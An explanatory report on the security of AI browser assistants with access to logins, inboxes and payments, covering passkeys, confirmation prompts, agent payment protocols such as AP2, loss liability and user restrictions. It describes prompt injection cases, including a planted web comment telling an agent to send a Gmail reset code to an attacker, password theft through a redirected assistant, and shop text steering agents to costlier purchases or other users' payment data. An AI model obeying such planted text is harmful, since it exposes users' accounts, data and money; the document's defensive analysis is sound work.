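A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The site stores the public key, while the private key stays on the user's device or in a password manager. When the user logs in, the site sends a random number. The user unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device uses it to sign the number. The site then checks the signature with the public key. The user has no password to type into a chat, and a signature made for one site does not work on another, so a fake copy of the site cannot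 use it.

Passkeys and codes protect the login, but a session that is already open does not require another login. In Zenity's attack on Comet, a second factor such as a code would have prevented the attacker from taking over the whole 1Password account but not from stealing individual passwords, The Decoder reported. Taking over the account required the attacker to log in from elsewhere, while the redirected assistant could steal passwords from the vault that was already open.

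Passkeys are also harder to use with assistants for now. 1Password's integration with Claude does not support them, and sites that use another company's login, such as "Sign with Google", may not work either. A user who relies on a passkey would have to sign in themselves and then let the assistant take over the logged-in session.

### Account recovery through the inbox

When a user forgets a password or loses a phone, the site often emails them a link or code, and anyone who can read that message can set a new password. An assistant with access to the user's inbox may therefore be able to help an attacker get into accounts that the user never signed the assistant in to.

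OpenAI's guide to ChatGPT agent describes an attack in which the assistant, while researching something on the web, reads a malicious comment instructing it to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to the attacker's website. The assistant needs access only to the inbox, not to the account the attacker wants.

Account recovery by email can undo the protection of a passkey. If a site lets anyone who controls the email address reset the login and register a new passkey, the account is only as secure as the inbox. Adding a code sent by email doesn't change this, since the assistant may be able to read both the reset message and the code. A physical security key or a code from a separate app is safer, if the site still requires it during recovery.

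Some services offer stricter account recovery. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced an optional setting for ChatGPT accounts. According to SQ Magazine, it replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys, tightens the recovery rules, and removes the option of getting back in through customer support. A user who loses every key and recovery method may therefore lose the account. The setting matters more now that a ChatGPT account can include a cloud browser with logged-in sessions, because anyone who took over the account might be able to use them. The setting does not prevent a web page from redirecting the assistant while the rightful owner is using it.

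### Which sites ask for the login again

Many sites require users to authenticate again before a sensitive change, even when they are already logged in. Google may ask users to verify their identity before they change a password, recovery phone number or two-step verification settings. GitHub asks before a user adds an SSH key or changes certain security settings, then allows further changes for a while without asking again. Banks commonly require a code or an approval in their app before a customer adds a payee. Many shops, however, let a logged-in customer change a delivery address without another check.

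These checks mostly apply to making changes, not to reading. GitHub's checks would not have stopped the leak in LayerX's test, because the assistants only opened a file the user was already allowed to see.

A check also helps only if the assistant cannot pass it alone. 1Password keeps an approved login available until the agent's session ends, so the user may not see a new request when a site asks for the password again. If the site requires a fingerprint or an approval on the user's phone, the assistant cannot complete an account change alone, but the user still has to notice that the request is unrelated to the task. Someone who asked for a summary of their orders and is then asked to approve a new recovery address should refuse, log the assistant out and check the account's settings from another device.

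## Purchases, transfers and the user's confirmation

Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy printer ink for no more than £40 and have it sent to their home. The assistant makes several choices before any money moves, and each can go wrong because of an attack or an honest mistake. If the card issuer declined any charge above £40, that would prevent only some of the errors:

| Choice | What can go wrong | Effect of a £40 limit per charge |
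|---|---|---|
| Seller | The assistant picks a fraudulent shop | None if the price is £40 or less |
| Item | It buys the wrong ink or starts a monthly subscription | None if each charge is £40 or less |
| Amount | Delivery fees or a larger quantity raise the total | Blocks a total above £40 |
| Delivery address | The ink goes to an old address or one an attacker has added | None |
| Payee | The money goes to someone other than the intended seller | Caps each payment at £40 |

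After the assistant places the order, the shop's payment processor uses a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to ask the card issuer, usually the user's bank, to authorise the amount. The issuer reserves the money, the shop often collects it when the goods ship, and the banks settle the payment, typically within a few days. The issuer learns the amount and the merchant, but usually not the item or the delivery address. It can therefore decline a £400 order, but it cannot detect that the assistant bought ink that does not fit the printer.

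### Which payments can be reversed

A user who spots a mistake quickly can often cancel the order before the shop ships it. After that, the chance of getting the money back depends largely on how the assistant paid.

When a user pays by card, the shop collects the money from the user's account, and the user can try to get it back through the card network's chargeback procedure. The user complains to the card issuer, which can reclaim the money through the shop's bank, though the shop can contest this with evidence. Chargebacks work best when the goods never arrived or didn't match their description. If the shop delivered exactly what the assistant ordered, the user may have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

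Many bank transfers now arrive within seconds, and a fraudster can move the money on almost as fast. The payer's bank can ask the receiving bank to return it, but usually cannot take it back. The victim's own bank may still refund them, as UK rules often require after fraud, but the banks then bear the loss.

In a cryptocurrency transfer, the user's wallet signs the payment and a network of computers then records it. After that, no bank can cancel it, and usually only the recipient can return the money. An assistant that can sign these transfers on its own is therefore more dangerous than one with a credit card, even if both have the same spending limit.

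### What a confirmation prompt shows

A confirmation prompt is only as reliable as the source of its text. If the assistant's model writes the text, a planted instruction that has redirected the model can also change the text. The user might then approve a payment of £180 to their plumber while the form contains an attacker's account number.

Browser software, rather than the model, could copy the payee and amount from the form into the confirmation prompt. The model could not alter them, but the software would have to find the right fields on a page that a stranger may have designed. A prompt in the bank's own app is safer because it shows the payment the bank is about to make. For many online payments, EU rules require the bank to show the payer the amount and payee, and the approval is valid only for that amount and payee.

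A correct payee name can still mislead the user. On a marketplace, the prompt may show the marketplace's name even though another company supplies the goods. For a bank transfer, the name helps only if the account number belongs to that payee. According to Finextra, the EU has agreed to require banks to check that the name and account number match before every transfer, as they already do for instant transfers in euros.

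A confirmation prompt can also be accurate but come too late. Suppose a false statement in a product listing leads the assistant to reject the cheapest suitable ink and choose a more expensive one. The prompt then shows the correct seller, item and price for the more expensive ink, and the user could discover the problem only by repeating the comparison they had asked the assistant to do.

### Habitual approval

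The user also has to read the prompt. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its approval prompts, and by August it put the share at 97%. Anthropic uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people pay less and less attention to what they approve. Most of the commands were probably safe, though, so a careful user would have accepted most of them too.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. When a prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's action filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

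Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may read a prompt more carefully when it covers a whole decision, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

These figures come from programming and may not carry over to payments. Most people understand a price more easily than a technical command, and they have more to lose from a mistake with their own bank account than from one in a test project. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing the prompts with auto mode.

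Research on browser warnings suggests that users don't inevitably approve prompts out of habit. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of the malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and up to a quarter of those in Chrome. But they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which often appear on harmless sites. Payment prompts may therefore work better if they are rare and usually justified.

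Habitual approval would also weaken SPIDES, whose perfect test result depended on a simulated user who was far more careful than Anthropic's testers.

### Scoped payment credentials

A scoped payment credential is a card number or token limited by amount, merchant, time or number of uses. A token is a substitute number that the card network or issuer can match to the real card. For the printer ink, an issuer could create a token that works once, at one shop, for up to £40, until midnight.

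The issuer declines any charge outside these limits, whatever the assistant has read or decided. If the token leaks, a thief cannot use it at another shop or after the purchase. The single-use limit also stops a subscription from renewing. But within these limits, the assistant could still buy the wrong ink or send it to the wrong address.

Some banks and card companies issue limited card numbers that work in a shop's ordinary payment form, so a browser assistant can use them without a special arrangement with the shop. Newer payment schemes for AI agents can carry more information about what the user authorised, but the assistant, the shop and the payment companies must all support them. If the assistant clicks "Buy now" with a saved card, the user has none of these protections.

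### Signed permissions in Google's protocol

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in 2025. It calls its signed permissions mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a purchase with the user present roughly as follows:

1. The assistant chooses products and assembles an order. The shop returns a signed record of it.
2. The assistant drafts a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Both contain a hash of the shop's record, which is a code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
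3. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app, shows the mandates to the user and obtains the signatures. This screen must not rely on a language model.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment credential for the order.
5. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the order it signed. Its payment processor checks the credential and takes the payment, and the assistant receives signed receipts.

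In autonomous mode, the user signs "open" mandates in advance and is not present for the purchase. These mandates set limits, which might include a maximum price and a list of permitted payees. When the assistant finds a suitable order, it signs the final mandates with its own key, and the shop and payment companies check them against the user's limits.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and treats every language model as a potential attacker. It accepts that an assistant may choose a bad product and relies on the signed limits to contain the loss.

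That protection works only if someone sets useful limits and someone else enforces them across several purchases. If a user authorises one purchase of up to £40, a redirected assistant might try to make three. AP2 forbids the assistant from signing a second purchase while the first is pending. It allows payment companies to reject overlapping purchases but does not require them to, so part of the protection depends on the assistant, which the attacker may control.

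### How the other schemes differ

Visa combines tokens with user-approved purchase instructions and checks on the agent's identity. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, users can preset dollar limits, merchant categories or approval prompts, which Visa loads into its network. Visa's separate Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops distinguish approved agents from malicious bots. But an approved agent would still pass this check if a web page had redirected it.

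*The Agent With Your Credit Card* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that Mastercard's tokens are specific to an agent, a range of merchants and the user's consent policy. Mastercard says that each purchase follows the permissions and limits the user has set. Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard describes as a record of the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the agent's dealings with the shop. When the user is present, the record confirms that they approved the cart. The Paypers reported that if the user is absent, the shop can use the record to decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

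OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. According to agentic-payment-research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, it connects a chatbot directly to a shop's checkout and uses Stripe's Shared Payment Token, whereas AP2 also records what the user authorised and under what conditions. Stripe designed the token to work only with a particular seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

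| Scheme | What it can enforce outside the model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A match between the order and the payment, and any limits the user signed | A bad choice within the limits, or limits that nobody set |
| Visa | The agent's identity, spending limits and merchant categories | The wrong item at a permitted shop |
| Mastercard | The agent's identity and the permissions on its token | A purchase that fits the permissions but not the user's wishes |
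| OpenAI and Stripe | The seller, the amount and the expiry time | The wrong item, quantity or address at that seller |

None of these controls can verify that an authorised purchase is the one the user wanted. In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, provided the agent was registered and had sent the company the customer's authenticated instructions. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* described this protection as a future benefit, and the company was still writing its specification for registering agents.

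There was also little experience with real purchases at that point. Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been as many press releases about agent purchases as actual transactions. Most of the security evidence therefore comes from test systems.

### Security tests of AP2

In January 2026, *Whispers of Wealth* reported the first known prompt injection attacks on an AP2 shopping assistant. The attacks could change how the assistant ranked products and make it disclose a user's data. According to the study, AP2 gives strong guarantees about which transaction goes through but does not constrain how the assistant decides on it. The study ran only ten trials of a single shopping task.

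A larger study followed in September. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, used the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample assistants run on by default. The attacker was a dishonest shop that controlled only the text it sent to the assistant. The researchers also built a defence that checks the assistant's wallet requests and shopping cart:

| What the attack made the assistant do | Attack success rate | Effect of the added defence |
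|---|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment methods | 90% | Blocked |
| Assemble a cart that did not match what the user was shown | 56% | Blocked |
| Choose a more expensive product | 73.3% | Flagged unauthorised spending for the user |

In the first attack, the assistant obtained labels such as the card type and last four digits, not full card numbers. An AP2 mandate could not prevent this because the lookup happens before there is an order to sign. The new defence stopped the first two attacks with no false alarms, because both left a mismatch that ordinary software could detect.

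The third attack left no mismatch, because the final order agreed with the listing in every detail. The shop's text contained a false factual claim but no instruction, so, like the email that falsely claims approval for a refund, it would get past a filter that looks only for planted instructions. The attack worked on all 17 Google models in the study. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of the two models from other companies, so the researchers think developers can train models to resist such claims. But shoppers can't check whether their assistant's model has had this training.

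The study also shows that a limit in the design can be missing from the product. AP2's sample assistant for purchases with the user present set no limits, and the accompanying software treated an empty list of limits as satisfied. But the sample for autonomous purchases included a price range and a list of permitted payees.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) lists 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight of them high in at least one type of system. The researchers found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. The ratings assume that the operator has added no defences, so they are more useful for deciding what to fix first than for estimating a shopper's risk.

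In one scenario, a user wanted a camera for no more than $50 but signed a permission to spend up to $80, with no restriction on the payee. The confirmation screen showed both terms, but misleading information had made them look like a normal allowance for the checkout. The shop then charged $80, and every signature was valid. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the screen show the exact maximum, state plainly when there is no payee restriction, and reject any maximum above the user's original limit.

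### What US banks found in October 2026

Many assistants reach bank accounts through the ordinary login page, where none of these permissions apply. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that major US banks had detected outside companies' AI agents operating in customer accounts. In most cases, the customers had given the agents permission and their login details, although most banks require customers to log in themselves.

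Some banks also noticed agents phoning call centres or doing things their users did not appear to have requested. But many banks could not reliably tell whether a customer had directed what an agent did, so an unexpected action could have come from an attack, a mistake by the agent or an instruction the bank did not know about.

This account relies mostly on unnamed sources and gives neither the number of cases nor the total losses. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Sources told Mills that the bank had nevertheless begun to block outside agents. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting them.

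Most banks already allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it. Like today's budgeting apps, an assistant with this access could see balances and transactions but could not use the connection to move money. A redirected assistant could still disclose the customer's financial information. Banks are also planning how to secure accounts and restore customers' access quickly after an incident.

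### Who bears a loss in the United States

US law treats bank accounts and credit cards differently. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E, limit how much a consumer can lose through unauthorised transfers from a bank account, including debit card payments. If a thief uses a lost or stolen card, the limit is $50 when the consumer tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss, and $500 after that. A consumer who does not report a fraudulent transfer within 60 days of the statement showing it can lose more than $500.

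*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that a customer's liability depends largely on when they report the unauthorized transfer. It adds that a bank cannot use its own terms to make customers liable for more than the rules allow. A bank's ban on sharing passwords with an assistant therefore does not settle who pays for an unauthorized transfer.

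Whether a payment by an assistant is unauthorised at all is a harder question. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) notes that the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access. Mondaq takes this to mean that the payment is presumed authorised even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) also warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. Its members are banks, which would otherwise bear many of these losses.

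The rule was written for people and does not specify whether software counts as a person with authority to move money. In November 2026, Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator. The bureau's 2021 guidance treated a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster had tricked the consumer into revealing login details. A user whose assistant followed a planted instruction could argue that the attacker initiated the transfer, but the bank could reply that the user willingly gave the assistant access.

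The assistant's maker may also have obligations under Regulation E, which the CFPB says covers any company that issues a means of access to an account and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers. A company that offered its own payment credential for assistants might meet this definition, but one whose assistant only clicks through a bank's website probably would not.

For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act limits the consumer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". According to Mondaq, that wording is broad enough to cover an assistant that exceeded its instructions. The cardholder can still dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, so an unwanted purchase is easier to reverse on a credit card than on a debit card.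 The Paypers reported that Chargebacks911, a company that handles card disputes, argues that existing procedures assume a human decided to buy.

### Who bears a loss in the UK and the EU

In the UK, a bank or other payment provider generally has to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. The customer can lose this protection by acting fraudulently, or by deliberately or very carelessly breaking the rules for keeping login details safe. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, says the central question is when an assistant's payment exceeds the authority the customer gave it. The answer depends on how the rules on consent, the bank's terms and liability for unauthorised payments interact.

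The UK has a separate scheme for people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. In most cases, the payer's provider must refund the consumer, and the receiving provider then bears half the cost, up to a cap of £85,000 (Freshfields, 2026). Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat payments by assistants in a similar way, but regulators have not yet said so. It is therefore unclear whether the scheme covers a fraud that deceives only the assistant. The scheme would not cover a payment that the assistant sends to the wrong person by mistake, with no fraud.

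The UK authorities acknowledge the gap. The FCA, the financial regulator, covers payments by AI agents in its *Regulatory Priorities* (2026), published in March. It will consider whether such payments require rule changes, according to Payment Expert (2026). In July, HM Treasury opened its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). According to Linklaters, the Treasury is asking how the standards for consent and authentication should change and who should be liable for unauthorised payments. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the government also sees uncertainty about liability as a barrier to adoption.

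The Competition and Markets Authority confirmed in March that UK consumer law already applies to purchases through AI agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. A shop therefore keeps its usual duties to the buyer. But Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* notes that no specific guidance covers an assistant that orders too much, pays the wrong merchant or misunderstands its instructions.

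Current EU law also requires payment providers to refund most unauthorised payments, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. In November 2025, the EU institutions agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* presents as increasing protection from online fraud. According to William Fry, the new rules treat a transaction as unauthorised if a fraudster initiates or changes it, and make the provider liable for the full amount. They also require a refund when a fraudster impersonates the customer's payment provider and tricks the customer into approving a payment, if the customer reports it to the police and the provider.

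An attacker who uses a planted instruction to replace the payee in a transfer has arguably changed the transaction. The wording fits less well if a false product description leads the assistant to make a payment within the user's limits, and not at all if the assistant makes a mistake with no attacker involved. The new rules will also take time to apply. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expected them to be published in the second half of 2026 and compliance to become mandatory in the first half of 2028.

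## Restrictions users and employers can set now

It is often unclear who would bear the loss from a redirected assistant, so users and employers have reason to limit the loss in advance. The case for restricting the assistant now, instead of waiting for a better model, has four steps:

1. No training or filter can guarantee that a model will never follow a planted instruction.
2. The most a redirected assistant can do depends on what it can reach, such as accounts, money and private files.
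3. A browser setting, a bank or a card issuer can limit that reach whatever the model decides.
4. Anyone who wants a dependable ceiling on their losses therefore has to limit what the assistant can reach.

A better model makes losses rarer but doesn't reduce the largest possible loss. A limit set by the user or employer can cap that loss, but only if something other than the model enforces it. For example, an instruction telling the model not to buy anything is no more reliable than the model itself.

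OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives businesses similar advice. It recommends working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before someone else has to make an independent decision. In one example, an agent reads customer records and drafts replies, which an employee approves before they go out. The employee controls whether the replies are sent, but the agent has already read the records and might disclose them by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what an agent can read and what it can send.

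### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A rule of thumb from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is that three kinds of access are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who can get text in front of an assistant with all three can make it collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

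The ability to communicate is the hardest to remove from a browser, because even loading an image or following a link can send data to another site. Willison lists attacks of this kind on products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others since 2023. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But users who mix tools from different vendors can create a dangerous combination that no single vendor can fix.

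Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers find a way to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes something or communicates externally.

A session here means a stretch of work that starts with a fresh context, so the model carries over nothing it has read before. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not act unless a person approves its actions or the developer has another reliable way to check them.

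Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders. They could remove B by giving it no real private data, though that suits a test system better than someone's inbox. They could restrict C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

### Checking a purchase against both rules

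The printer ink purchase has all three parts of the trifecta: the shop's pages contain text from strangers, the assistant has the user's address and can use a saved card, and the checkout form sends information out.

But the trifecta covers only data theft, and a seller can trick the assistant into a bad purchase without stealing any data. If the browser lets the assistant visit only one shop, it cannot send the user's details to an attacker's site, but a dishonest seller on that shop could still use the text of a listing to trick it into ordering 20 cartridges with the saved card.

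The Rule of Two applies here because placing an order changes something, which is property C. For the assistant to buy the ink unsupervised, the user would have to remove one of the three properties. Removing exposure to untrusted content (A) is difficult because even a reputable shop shows reviews and other sellers' listings. Without access to private data (B), the assistant could fill a basket as a guest but could not pay. The user can restrict C by letting the assistant prepare the order and completing the payment themselves.

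Meta describes a hypothetical travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the customer's private details, but a person must confirm every reservation or deposit. The assistant also cannot open web addresses it composed itself, because an address can carry stolen data.

Splitting the task into two sessions also helps. In the first, a logged-out assistant compares ink prices on twenty sites. The user chooses a product, opens a new session and gives the assistant only the product's name and the shop. An instruction planted on a comparison site then never reaches the session where the assistant can pay, although a false claim on that site may have influenced the user's choice.

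The Rule of Two does not distinguish between amounts of money. Access to a £60 card and access to a savings account both count as sensitive, so a user who follows the rule still has to decide how much money to expose. Meta also warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, or against a user who approves a request without reading it.

### What each restriction removes and what it costs

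**Logged-out use** keeps the assistant out of the user's accounts. OpenAI recommended it for Atlas whenever a task did not need an account, and otherwise advised users to sign in only to the sites the task required. Now that Atlas is gone, users can get much the same effect from a separate browser where they have not signed in to anything. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the app's own browser for public pages and reserves the extension for tasks that need the user's signed-in accounts. While logged out, the assistant cannot see order history, members' prices or saved addresses.

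**A separate browser profile** has its own cookies, saved passwords and extensions. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends one without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. A separate profile also helps keep private pages out of the conversation, because Claude takes a screenshot of the active tab when the user opens its side panel. The user has to switch between profiles and sign in again to any account the assistant needs. Those accounts may stay signed in after the task is done, which can weaken the protection. Syncing both profiles with the same Google account may also copy the user's saved passwords into the assistant's profile.

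**A list of permitted sites** keeps the assistant away from unfamiliar pages and makes it harder to send data to an attacker's site. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, users can allow or block individual sites, and these choices override the general setting. That setting has three options: ask about every site, let ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow everything, which OpenAI does not recommend. The second option is convenient, but it relies on a model's judgement instead of a fixed list.

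These lists apply to whole sites, so permitting a marketplace exposes the assistant to every seller's listings. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that even on a site the user always allows, Claude still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation. The main drawback of a short list is that the assistant cannot find better prices at shops that are not on it.

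**Withholding email access** removes more risk than any other setting. An email account contains private data, receives text from anyone who knows the address, and can send messages, so it has all three parts of the trifecta. It also receives password reset links for other accounts. Without access, the assistant cannot summarise messages or find a parcel's tracking number. The user can copy the tracking number into the chat, which is safer than pasting the whole email because some models too readily follow instructions in pasted text.

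**Narrow instructions** make it harder for a planted instruction to pass as part of the task. OpenAI advises against asking an assistant to review the inbox and take whatever action is needed. "Find the date of my dentist's appointment" would be safer, and it gives an action filter a definite task to check each action against. But narrow instructions do not limit what the assistant can access, and OpenAI says only that they make attacks harder.

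**A low-limit card** caps purchases at a limit enforced by the card issuer. This works only if the assistant has no other way to pay. If a user enters a card with a £60 limit at a shop where their ordinary credit card is already saved, a redirected assistant could use the credit card instead. Setting up the card takes time, and a low limit can block legitimate purchases such as a hotel booking with a deposit.

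**Bank alerts** help the user notice an unwanted payment sooner, but they don't prevent it. Noticing sooner can be enough to cancel an order before it ships, or to report a transfer while the law still limits the user's loss. An alert usually comes too late to stop an instant transfer, and bank alerts don't cover stolen documents. Alerts should go to the user's phone rather than an inbox the assistant can manage, because a redirected assistant could delete them there. If small purchases trigger frequent alerts, the user may start to ignore them.

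### What vendors block or supervise by default

The restrictions that Anthropic and OpenAI place on money have changed between versions of their products, becoming looser in some respects and stricter in others. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* described the earliest version of Anthropic's extension, and the companies' help pages cover the later ones:

| Product | Financial sites | Purchases and payments |
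|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, 2025 pilot | Blocked | User had to confirm |
| Claude in Chrome, late 2026 | Claude asks for permission first | Prohibited, according to the August permissions guide |
| ChatGPT Atlas, until August 2026 | Assistant paused to make sure the user was watching | User had to confirm |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, July 2026 | Public pages only, with no signing in | Not possible |
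| ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 | No special rule listed, but ChatGPT asks before opening any new site | ChatGPT asks for confirmation |

Anthropic's pages differ on which sites are blocked. In late November, its safety page listed only adult and pirated content. In early December, *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still included banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories that might be blocked by default. A user can check whether a bank's site is blocked by asking Claude to open its public home page while logged out.

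The rules on purchases are also unclear. Anthropic's permissions guide prohibits Claude from making purchases or financial transactions in any mode. The safety page prohibits only stock trading and investment transactions, and holds users responsible for any purchases Claude makes. The guide also prohibits following instructions from emails or web content, but Anthropic cannot guarantee that Claude will never do so. At least part of the list therefore describes how Claude is supposed to behave, and users should not rely on it as an enforced limit.

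In July, OpenAI had the cloud browser stop at any page that required a login or payment. By November, it could continue past both with the user's help. OpenAI's rule for Atlas, that someone should watch while the assistant uses a financial site, is poorly suited to a browser designed to run unattended.

Google's design for Chrome requires confirmation before the assistant opens a bank's site, while Microsoft advises people new to its assistant not to use it for banking.

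### Gartner's advice to employers

In December 2025, the advisory firm Gartner told its business customers to block AI browsers. Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote in the firm's report that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*.

Prompt injection was only one reason for Gartner's advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner also warned that assistants might book the wrong flights, enter an employee's login on a fraudulent site or send company data to the vendor's servers. Employees might also have an assistant complete their compulsory security training. Gartner thought the remaining risk of mistakes could justify a longer ban at cautious companies, so fixing prompt injection alone would not have changed its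 advice for every company.

Critics objected to the ban more than to the list of risks. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called the ban futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last. He preferred assessing the AI services behind each browser.

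Gartner does not appear to have withdrawn the advice, but the products have changed. Atlas, one of the two browsers usually named in reports of the advice, no longer exists. An employer that blocked only Atlas would not have blocked OpenAI's Chrome extension, which works in a browser the company already permits. In 2026, Gartner published a guide to secure enterprise browsers, which employers can manage centrally. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* quotes Gartner's forecast that 25% of organisations will use at least one by 2028 to strengthen their remote access tools, up from about 10%. Palo Alto Networks has an interest in publicising this forecast, and the forecast is not an approval of AI assistants.

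Employers can limit the use of AI browser assistants without banning them. Anthropic lets administrators switch off its extension or restrict it to approved sites. The extension is off by default for organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law. Even after an administrator at one of these organisations turns it on, Claude cannot open any site until the administrator allows specific ones or changes the default policy. A company could apply the same approach to other data by starting with an empty list of approved sites and adding one only when a task requires it.

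OpenAI recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials that work only for a particular task and system. In its example, an agent that processes invoices finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent may be allowed to pay this supplier, and the price may be within its spending limit, but nobody has authorised it to renew a contract. OpenAI therefore recommends a separate approval for any new commitment.

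### A bank session and a £60 card

The following figures are invented. One assistant works in a logged-in bank session with £5,000 in the account. Another has a card that can spend a total of £60 at one shop. Each has a 1% chance of being redirected once in a year, and the attacker then takes everything available, with no refund. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the amount:

| | Bank session | £60 card |
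|---|---|---|
| Chance of redirection in a year | 1% | 1% |
| Maximum loss | £5,000 | £60 |
| Expected loss in a year | £50 | £0.60 |

Suppose a better model cuts the first assistant's chance of being redirected to a tenth, while the second keeps the old model. The expected loss from the bank session falls to £5, still more than eight times the expected loss from the card. The chance would have to fall to 0.012%, an 83-fold improvement, for the two expected losses to be equal. The maximum loss from the bank session would still be £5,000.

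In practice, the chances would probably differ. An attacker gains little from a card that works at one shop, unless they sell goods there. The bank might require approval for a new payee or refund the loss, which would make the bank session less dangerous than it appears in the table, but an overdraft would make it more dangerous. The card's limit also has to be a total, because if it renewed every month and nobody noticed the charges, the user could lose £720 in a year. The figures leave out private information, though a bank session also exposes the user's statements.

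On these figures, switching to the card saves an average of £49.40 a year. Few households can judge a possible £5,000 loss by its average, because on these assumptions a customer loses either nothing or the entire balance. A bank with a million customers can budget for an average loss of £50 each. A customer who cared only about the average might reasonably decline the restriction if they valued the lost time and convenience at more than £49.40 a year.

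### Which tasks to hand over

The size of the possible loss, the chance of reversing it and the time the assistant saves together suggest the following grades:

| Task | Worst likely result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices | A misleading recommendation | Suitable, logged out |
| Buying a known item | The card's limit, spent on the wrong thing | Suitable with a low-limit card and a named shop |
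| Paying a bill | A transfer to an attacker | Assistant prepares, user pays |
| Moving savings | Loss of most of the savings | Unsuitable |
| Changing account recovery details | Loss of the account and others that depend on it | Unsuitable |

Comparing prices takes the assistant to many unfamiliar pages, so it may encounter more planted instructions than in any other task on the list. The task still gets the best grade because a logged-out assistant with no card can do little harm if it follows them. The user should check the price on the shop's own page before relying on the comparison.

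Asking the assistant to buy a specific product is safer than asking for "a good printer", because the user can tell whether the order is right. They should still check the delivery address, because a card's spending limit does not control where the order is sent.

Paying a bill carries a moderate risk because bills often arrive by email, and anyone can email a false one. The assistant can find the total and the due date, and the user can then pay a saved payee in the bank's app. For a regular bill, a direct debit saves more time and does not involve an assistant.

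Moving savings takes a few minutes and most people do it rarely, so letting an assistant do it saves little time and gives the assistant access to a large sum. Even a transfer between the user's own accounts can do harm if it moves money from an account with strict withdrawal rules to one the assistant can spend from.

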